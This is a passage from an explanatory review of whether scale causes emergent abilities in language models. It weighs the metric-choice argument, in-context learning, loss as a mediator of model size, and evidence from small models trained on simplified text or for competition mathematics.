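From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. The exact-match score hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 3 percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Mistakes on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that assuming independence still reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

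Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.3 would get about one answer in 400 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear unable to add. Large gaps in size between the biggest models can also make a steep rise look sudden.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. They scored the same outputs with two metrics. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, improved steadily. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Since the outputs were identical, only the metric can explain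 why the two curves have different shapes. The experiment is less informative about how smooth the underlying improvement is, because it had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a range that includes the 13 billion at which Wei and colleagues place the threshold for three-digit arithmetic.

Across BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics ever showed signs of emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92 per cent would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped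 and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs, its average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the network appeared to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. They say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the abilities reported earlier.

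### Jumps under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric and thought it could at best partly explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where a model does not have to get a whole string of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. If a model facing two options raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score barely changes, from 0.26 to 0.24.

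All-or-nothing marking explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the model started to get each question right at a different size, the average would rise gradually even with all-or-nothing marking. A sharp rise in the average means that the model starts to get many questions right at about the same size, and the marking does not explain why that happens.

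Wei and colleagues also tried partial-credit metrics on three tasks where the model writes its own answer, and the jump remained under all of them. Two of the metrics were BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the model's wording with a reference answer. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this reply because they show that a small change in the error per token can produce a large change in either score. BLEU can give zero to a three-word answer that matches the reference exactly, because it looks for runs of four words.

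Another of their analyses partly supports the mirage argument. On six emergent tasks, larger LaMDA models had lower loss even while accuracy was still close to chance, so the small models were learning something that their scores did not reflect. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, however, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers separated only at the size where accuracy rose. A model that has learned what an answer should look like will give more probability to every plausible answer, right or wrong. This lowers its loss on the correct answer without making it better at choosing between them. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide a fairly abrupt change in the ability being tested.

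Berti and colleagues raise a similar objection to token edit distance. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, its answer is only one edit away from the correct 9724, but it is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test set on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gentle. They consider the criterion for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis too strict, because it requires the range of scores to be more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have a ratio of only 8.5.

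Other researchers have found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports an abrupt change on MMLU even under the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues' *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their seed still formed separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those models were small, so if the breaks are real, abrupt change does not require a large model.

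The choice of metric seems to explain part of the jump on tasks with long answers, but it explains results on multiple-choice tests less well. Neither result counts against scale as a cause. In the formula used by Schaeffer and colleagues, model size, N, is the only quantity that varies from model to model. Raising it improves performance under every metric, though the shape of the curve depends on the metric. If a small model gets each token right with probability 0.5 and a large one with probability 0.9, the larger size adds 0.4 to the chance of a correct token and 0.56 to the chance of a correct five-token answer.

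If the improvement is smooth, nothing special may have happened inside GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. The idea that scale suddenly turns an ability on would also lose support. Ability would instead seem to increase gradually with size, which would give developers finer control over the result. The jump can still matter to users, who usually need the whole sum to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want.

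### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Lu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the models had the emergent abilities at all. Most of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected put solved examples in the prompt, so a high score might show only that the model is good at learning from examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. The team separated the effects of examples in the prompt, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions.

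Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than chance on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mainly requires memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Instruction tuning generally raised scores, but Lu and colleagues did not think it produced genuine reasoning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

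The experiment shows that examples in the prompt make a large difference to big models, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size. Together with the earlier scaling curves, it suggests that size and examples interact, as size and training text do in the invented table above. In this interaction, large models succeed where small ones fail if the prompt includes examples, and both do badly without them. If that is right, the cause is best described as the combination of a large model and a suitable prompt.

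In-context learning also improves with scale, as Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3. If scale improves in-context learning, and in-context learning produces the high scores, then scale causes the scores indirectly. Lu and colleagues would still have made an important discovery, that one general ability lies behind many that had looked separate. A developer worried about unexpected new abilities might find this reassuring, since there would be fewer independent abilities to watch for.

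Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to later models, citing scores of 96.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a school mathematics test and 87.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 on doctoral-level science questions. These scores make it hard to maintain that language models can do little beyond memory and grammar. But both systems had extensive further training after pre-training, and the scores do not separate the effect of that training from the effect of size. In the original test, models without instruction tuning may also have failed tasks given without examples only because the prompts did not make clear what kind of answer was expected.

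### Causal inference from models that developers have released

Training many large models under controlled conditions is expensive, so several researchers have instead studied models that developers have already published. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, tested thousands of them on the same benchmarks. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six of its tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang found that size was related to performance on all 12 tests, but they found no sharp transition on any of them. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

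A gradual curve across thousands of models is compatible with abrupt changes within each family. GPT-3 and LaMDA crossed their thresholds for arithmetic at very different sizes, and averaging over many such families would turn the jumps into a slope. Sun and Wang's result is therefore evidence against a threshold that all models share, but weaker evidence about what happens when one developer enlarges one model.

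Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, asked how much scale leaves unexplained. They collected 92 models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters and recorded details of their architecture and training text. They then trained one program to predict test scores from the numbers of parameters and tokens alone, and another that could also use these details. For comparison, they calculated the error from always guessing the median score. The table gives the average error in percentage points on four of the tests.

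| Test | Guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |

Adding details beyond parameter and token counts improved the predictions on every test, by 3 to 28 per cent, but those two counts accounted for most of the accuracy. On MMLU they reduced the prediction error by more than 8 points, while everything else reduced it by less than half a point. Scale explained much less of the variation in programming performance, where the share of code in the training text also mattered.

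These figures measure prediction, and they could overstate the causal role of scale. Newer models often have both more training tokens and better data. Liu and colleagues started with parameters and tokens and added the other features afterwards, so their method attributed to scale any improvement that either could explain. They warn that only experiments can support causal claims. They ran a few, training models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text, and the results mostly agreed with their predictions about code and web pages. These models were all the same size, so the experiments support an effect of data but don't compare it with the effect of scale. Liu and colleagues also left the arithmetic tests out of their estimates because few models scored above zero. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about the kind of task that started the debate about emergence.

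Researchers can also use released models to look for a few underlying capabilities that explain scores on many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, argues that existing methods of this kind do not separate capability well enough from scale. If an estimate of general ability partly measures size, its correlation with size proves little. The thesis proposes a method that models both, and reports that it fits the leaderboard results better and predicts scores outside the range of its data more accurately.

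*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether relationships found in older models still hold. It uses leaderboard results to estimate the highest accuracy models can reach on each task, then checks those estimates against later models, including some that Allen AI and NVIDIA released in late 2025. The estimates held on all the tasks except the hardest mathematics problems, which had several notable outliers. Newer training methods may have had their largest effect on what models can achieve in mathematics, but comparing older and newer models cannot identify which change was responsible.

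The most explicitly causal of these studies is *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed more than 1,500 models from the leaderboard, many of them fine-tuned from the same pre-trained base model. The base model is a confounder, a common cause of the capabilities under study. After controlling for it, they inferred that general problem-solving ability affects the ability to follow instructions, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. The inference assumes that these relationships are linear and that a few hidden capabilities account for the scores.

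Controlling for the base model makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes nearly all the variation in scale, because fine-tuned versions of one model normally have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training. Within such a group, scale can only be an enabling condition in Cheng and Novick's sense. A developer may be able to use the chain that Jin and colleagues describe to decide what to work on once the base model is fixed, but not to determine whether a larger base model would have been better at mathematics.

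## Whether training loss accounts for the effect of scale

Larger models usually reach a lower pre-training loss than smaller models trained on the same text. If emergent abilities depend on this loss, size might affect them only by lowering it. A small model could then gain the same abilities through longer training, and knowing a model's size would not help predict its abilities once its loss was known.

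### Mediation and screening off

On this account, loss mediates the effect of size on ability. If there is no other route, loss screens off size from ability, so that size gives no further information about the ability once the loss is known:

P(ability | loss, size) = P(ability | loss).

Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters and another with 10 billion both have a loss of 2.1, because the smaller one was trained on far more text. According to the equation, they are equally likely to be able to add. If larger models do better at the same loss, size affects ability in some way that loss doesn't measure. Researchers have to vary the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters to make this comparison, so that models of different sizes reach the same loss.

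The equation is not true by definition. A model's chance of giving a correct answer depends on its loss on that answer, whereas pre-training loss is an average over the whole training text, most of which is unrelated to the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* points out that the loss on an answer may also depend on model size if the training text contains nothing similar.

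Even if the equation holds, loss may not cause the ability. Once a town's barometer reading is known, also knowing its altitude might not improve a prediction of the boiling point of water there, because the reading closely tracks air pressure. But altitude affects the boiling point by changing the pressure, which the barometer only measures. Loss could likewise be a good measure of whatever connects size to ability.

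### Loss and performance in 31 models

The main evidence for the equation comes from the same paper. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. These covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exams and math word problems. All the models had the same tokenizer, architecture and mix of training text.

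The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens each. Developers usually reduce the size of parameter adjustments towards the end of training, on a schedule that depends on the planned number of tokens. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not completed its schedule, so it can perform worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point.

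The researchers plotted scores against loss and found that models of different sizes fell largely on one curve for each benchmark. Plotting scores from the long runs against compute instead gave a separate curve for each size on most benchmarks. Loss therefore predicted performance better than compute did in these models.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three long runs stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8k. MMLU and C-Eval showed the same threshold when performance was measured by the probability of the correct option or by the Brier score. The Brier score fell before that, but only towards 0.75, which a model gets on any four-option question by giving each option a probability of 25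 per cent.

The four benchmarks share a threshold, which is surprising because they differ in subject, language and answer format. Du and colleagues suspect that the four are harder than the other eight. The reading test RACE also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples, but it supplies the passage the questions are about. Scores on it rose from the start.

None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four threshold benchmarks, so the loss threshold of 2.2 rests on three training runs, one at each size. The published correlations between loss and score are strong, but they combine all three sizes, so they cannot show whether size affects the score at a given loss. Any conclusion about that depends on how closely the points for the three sizes overlap in the graphs.

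### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If chance performance counts as zero, the score on such an ability is:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as L falls. The definition covers an ability that appears partway through a training run, while the number of parameters stays fixed. It also allows a small, well-trained model to have an ability that a larger one lacks. Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, a result that Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

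But loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained and measured in the same way. LLaMA and GPT-3 were trained on different text, so comparing their published losses would not show whether loss explains the difference on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public body of text and correcting for differences in vocabulary. The definition also does not establish that lower loss causes an ability, which could appear below a certain loss for another reason.

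### From a loss threshold to a threshold size

A loss threshold implies a threshold size for any given amount of training text. With the number of tokens fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as follows:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

L∞ is the floor that loss approaches as the model grows, and N₀ and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from trained models. The ability appears when L(N) falls below η, which requires

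(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞,

and therefore

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The last step works only if the floor is below the threshold. Otherwise no number of parameters is enough.

This example uses invented constants, with a threshold of η = 2.2, a floor of 1.8, α = 0.3 and N₀ = 10⁸. The threshold is 0.4 above the floor, and 0.4^(−1/0.3) is about 21, so the threshold size is about 21N₀, or 2.1 billion parameters. The table gives the threshold size for other floors.

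| Floor (L∞) | Gap (η − L∞) | Threshold size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 billion |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 21 billion |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 215 billion |
| 2.2 | 0 | none |

More training text lowers the floor on loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains this with a widely used formula that divides loss into a part that cannot be removed, a part caused by the model's limited size, and a part caused by limited data. When the number of tokens is fixed, the first and third parts make up the floor, and extra text reduces the third. Repeating old text also helps, but less with each pass and only up to a limit.

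The same ability can therefore emerge at different model sizes in two families that differ only in how much text they were trained on. This might partly explain why a LaMDA model failed at arithmetic that a smaller GPT-3 model, trained on more text, could partly do.

The threshold size is also sensitive to small errors in the loss threshold η. Lowering η from 2.2 to 2.15, with the floor still at 1.8, would raise the threshold size from 2.1 to 3.3 billion parameters, so an estimate of "about 2.2" would give only a rough idea of the size a developer needs.

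### Changing the model and the training text

Du and colleagues checked their result against two model families that other teams had trained. For LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they read the losses and scores off published graphs. Most points fell on one curve, but during the first tenth of its training tokens, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing of the published curves might explain this exception. The Pythia models also shared a curve on each test.

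Neither the Pythia nor the LLaMA results test the threshold itself, because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8k and the LLaMA team had not published the necessary curves for those benchmarks. The results support the claim that loss screens off scale for abilities that improve gradually, but they provide little evidence about emergent abilities.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger set of comparisons, using more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) had used such relationships to predict results on a new training dataset from a few runs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the same curve relating the two losses.

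Changing the model's size or the training settings had almost no effect on the curve, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. At a given loss, model size therefore seems to make no further difference in these experiments, but the training data does.

These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a comparison of published models. But they measure the loss on correct answers, which can fall without the model getting better at choosing between answers. Mamba never scored above chance on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers still followed the usual curve.

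Training text can affect accuracy even when loss stays almost the same. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version only on text in the new language and the other on a mix that included 20 per cent English. The two versions reached almost the same perplexity in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The version without English had quickly lost most of its capacity for in-context learning.

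Berti and colleagues say that this directly contradicts Du and colleagues' prediction. That claim seems too strong, because Du and colleagues compared models trained on the same mixture of text. The two Llama versions were also the same size, so comparing them cannot show that size has an effect beyond loss. The comparison does show that a model can have a low loss on one kind of text and still lack an ability it needs for a test.

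### Architectures with equal loss but different abilities

Architecture can also affect ability independently of loss. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) studied looped models, which pass their internal representations through the same layers several times. Looping a 12-layer model twice adds no parameters but uses about as much computation as a 24-layer model. The team trained ordinary and looped models on 250 billion tokens of the same text. They also trained a 24-layer model with an extra term in its training objective that pushed successive blocks of layers to become similar, though each kept its own parameters.

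| Model | Perplexity | Factual recall | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 layers, made similar | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The scores are average percentages on groups of tests. The two 24-layer models have the same number of parameters and almost the same perplexity, yet one scores 7 points higher on mathematics. The looped model also beats the ordinary 24-layer model on mathematics, despite having fewer parameters and a worse perplexity. When Saunshi and colleagues plotted factual recall scores against loss during training, looped and ordinary models followed much the same line. Loss was a good predictor of memorisation but a poorer one of reasoning.

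These results also separate the number of parameters from the number of steps in the calculation, two aspects of scale that usually grow together. In an artificial test of adding 32 three-digit numbers, one layer applied 12 times was right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with always for 12 separate layers and never for one layer applied once. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped models learned to follow a chain of links. Ordinary models of the same depth did not learn this under identical training, even with eight times the parameters. They could learn it with a lower learning rate (smaller parameter adjustments) or extra supervision, so they did not lack the capacity for it. According to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), other researchers have found that a model trained with varying numbers of loops performs better when it runs more of them.

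Du and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so their claim does not cover looped models. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) comes closer to testing that claim, because adding layers is a normal way to enlarge a transformer. It examined whether deeper models are better at handling new combinations of familiar words and structures. Deeper models had lower perplexity and generalised better, and they still generalised better after correcting for perplexity and performance on the fine-tuning task. Most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Depth therefore seems to affect this ability partly in a way that loss does not measure.

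### Larger models with the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested model size more directly. They generated artificial training text in three ways: with a random grammar, a simpler statistical process, and an existing language model. Because they knew how the text had been generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models of several sizes until each nearly reached it. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal representations.

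Increasing model size while loss stayed almost the same improved probe accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text. Accuracy also kept rising when the researchers continued training after the loss had stopped falling. They also trained a model partly to perform badly on later tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normal model, but its accuracy on one grammar task was 83 per cent instead of 90.

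Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to flatter solutions, meaning ones where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They prove, under certain assumptions, that ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss. A larger network can reproduce a smaller one, for example by setting its extra parameters to zero, so it has at least as many flat solutions available. In the grammar experiment, larger models reached flatter solutions, and probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent while the loss hardly changed. If this explanation is right, size affects performance through flatness as well as through loss.

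Du and colleagues reply that the theory applies only near the minimum loss, which large language models are far from reaching. They also point out that the experiments involved further training, whereas their own models answered prompts without it. The second point is important because two models that predict every token with the correct probability should give the same answers to prompts that resemble their training text, even if they represent that text differently. The probe measures what can be learned from those representations with further training, which is a different ability.

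But the reply does not explain an earlier result that Liu and colleagues mention. Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller models with similar perplexity, and in-context learning requires no further training. The equation may therefore be a good approximation for models trained with one recipe.

### Whether loss is a cause or a summary

The goal of lowering the loss is one cause of what a model learns, because it determines how training adjusts the parameters. But the average loss at the end of training is calculated from the model's predictions and plays no part in producing its answers.

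Developers can change training loss only indirectly, for example by adding parameters, training for longer or choosing different text, and each of these changes could also affect an ability in other ways. Saunshi and colleagues raised mathematics scores by 7 points without appreciably changing the loss.

An average can also conceal differences in what two models have learned. Suppose that 90 per cent of the tokens come from web pages and 10 per cent from sums. One model has a loss of 2.2 on web pages and 1.0 on sums, while another has 2.1 and 1.9. Both have an average of 2.08:

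0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 2.08.

Training loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss even if one is much better at sums. This would rarely happen if all models trained with the same recipe learned the same things in the same order, and loss would then reliably indicate how much each model had learned. That would explain why the points in Du and colleagues' graphs overlap, and why changing the data or the architecture breaks the pattern.

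A model can also learn parts of one task at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers on several number sequences that interrupted one another. When an earlier sequence resumed, the model had to use a label to identify it and predict its next entry, then predict the entries after that. The models learned to predict the later entries well before they learned to predict the first one from the label, and the two skills used separate internal mechanisms. The researchers found a similar gap in the checkpoints of a language model learning to translate from examples.

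Size may influence what a model learns first. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most. A larger model has enough capacity left over for the biographies. On this account, size affects an ability by changing what the model learns, and the average loss reflects that change.

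Berti and colleagues regard the evidence from Du and colleagues as correlational and think loss and emergent abilities probably have a common cause. The obvious candidate is what the model has learned. Loss would then be useful for predicting an ability but would not cause it.

### Why an indirect cause is still a cause

Size can still cause emergent abilities whether loss is a mediator or a summary. With the same invented constants and a floor of 1.8, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.30 and lacks the ability. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, has the ability and a loss of 2.13. The total effect of size meets Woodward's criterion because changing only the number of parameters, with compute rising in proportion, changes the outcome.

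The direct effect of size is the effect of changing size while holding loss fixed. Suppose extra text lowers the smaller model's floor to 1.63, so that its loss is 2.13, the same as the larger model's. If loss screens off size, the smaller model now has the ability too, and the direct effect is zero, even though the total effect of size was the difference between having the ability and lacking it.

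Comparing only models with equal loss removes the effect that size has by lowering loss. If those models performed equally well, that would show that parameters and training text can substitute for each other over the range compared, but the larger model's parameters may still have contributed to its performance.

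## Whether a minimum size is necessary

Developers may be able to give almost any ability to a small model if more training text can make up for fewer parameters. But there could be a size below which no training helps. The minimum capacity for an ability is the size of the smallest model that can acquire it under any training considered. GPT-3's threshold for three-digit addition was 13 billion parameters, so the minimum capacity for that task is at most 13 billion and could be far lower. Proving that no smaller model could do the task is harder, because the proof has to cover models that nobody has trained.

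### Abilities that later appeared in smaller models

Instruction following is the ability to do an unfamiliar task from a description of it. Developers teach it through a kind of fine-tuning called instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues describe how the minimum model size for this ability fell in the literature of 2022. In experiments with LaMDA, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Sanh and colleagues then got similar behaviour from T5 models with 11 billion parameters. T5 has a separate part that reads the whole prompt before the answer begins, and models with this design usually do better after fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, which used human ratings to make highly rated answers more probable. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of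 much larger models.

These teams did not all measure the same thing. A model can get high ratings from people and still fail some of the tasks that the 68-billion-parameter model could do. The results show that useful instruction following does not require 68 billion parameters, but not that the smallest model matched the largest.

MMLU allows a fairer comparison because its questions stayed the same. In 2022, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues thought this might mean that answering knowledge questions on so many subjects requires a larger model, at least without access to external memory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 40 per cent for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 61 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5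 billion.

The fall looks smaller when measured in compute. The Qwen model had 18 trillion training tokens, 60 times as many as GPT-3, so its training took about

6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

The Qwen model used about half as much training compute as the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Much of the Qwen model's success may therefore come from using more training text to make up for having fewer parameters. This cannot explain the Gemma model's success, because its 2 trillion training tokens imply only about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the amount at which the models of 2022 still failed. Better text or training methods probably helped, and some exam questions may also have been in the training text.

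### Models trained on simplified language

Small models might fail because ordinary language is too varied for them. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, tested this by simplifying the training text. They compiled a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of adults talking to children, then filtered a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, keeping only passages in which at most 1.5 per cent of the words were missing from the list. They trained 36 models with between 1 million and 165 million parameters. The main comparison uses two models trained on 22 billion tokens of simplified text.

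The researchers gave these models eight tests, on subjects including grammar, common sense and elementary science, with no solved examples in the prompt. They also made a simplified version of each test, keeping only the questions that used words from the list. Pythia and OPT are families of models trained on ordinary text. The table gives average accuracy; random guessing would average 0.45.

| Model | Parameters | Standard tests | Simplified tests |
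|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified training text | 100 million | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Simplified training text | 165 million | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.66 | 0.67 |

On simplified tests, the 165-million-parameter model did slightly better than a Pythia model six times its size, and 10 points better than a Pythia model of about its own size. Its lead over the larger Pythia model depends on one test, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without it, the small model averages 0.62 and the larger Pythia model averages 0.63. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the small model matches the larger one, but the evidence that it does better is weak.

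The small model arguably has a different ability from the larger Pythia model. On the standard tests it did no better than the Pythia model of its own size, so it learned to handle simple English and not English in general. Muckatira and colleagues restricted the tests deliberately, to find out whether small models fail because they have too little capacity for the complexity of the language. Their result suggests that the minimum capacity for understanding text depends on how varied the text is. It cannot show that 165 million parameters are enough for what the larger Pythia model does with ordinary text.

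The experiment also provides little evidence about emergent abilities. Pythia's average on the standard tests rises only from 0.57 to 0.61 between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, so there was no large jump to reproduce. Most of the abilities in the original catalogue depended on solved examples in the prompt, and these did not help the simplified models. On seven of the simplified tests, the average for the 165-million-parameter model fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that learning from examples may need a larger model even when the language is simple.

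### Small models that solve competition mathematics

In 2022, multi-step reasoning seemed to need a very large model. Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model worked examples that include the intermediate steps, so that it writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this helped only the versions of LaMDA with at least 68 billion parameters.

Models with under 2 billion parameters now solve much harder problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, describes VibeThinker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the company's training, the underlying model's score rose from 6.7 to 80.3 per cent on the 2024 exam and from 4.3 to 74.4 per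 cent on the 2025 exam.

The training began with distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions, usually written by a larger model. The team kept the versions that produced the most varied solutions in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and averaged their parameters. It then used reinforcement learning, giving the most weight to problems that the model currently solved about half the time. The company puts the cost of both stages at $7,800, not counting the training of the underlying model.

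The table compares VibeThinker with other models. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and Ouro is a looped transformer that runs its layers four times. The scores in the first seven rows come from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* and the last two from Xu and colleagues, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
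|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, distilled | 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek, distilled | 7 billion | 57.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 61.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 73.0 | 66.7 |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 65.0 | 46.3 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 64.7 | 50.3 |
| VibeThinker | 1.5 billion | 80.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.0 |

VibeThinker scores roughly as well on these exams as the first version of R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. The exams were public months before the company's report, so exam questions in the training data could have raised the scores. But several teams have trained models with a few billion parameters that solve a large share of the problems, so it is very unlikely that such reasoning requires tens of billions.

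Larger models still score higher when the method stays roughly the same. Among the Qwen3 models, the score on the 2025 exam triples between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's larger distilled model also scores much higher than the smaller one. This ability therefore did not require the threshold scale, although size is still one of its causes.

### What a large teacher contributes

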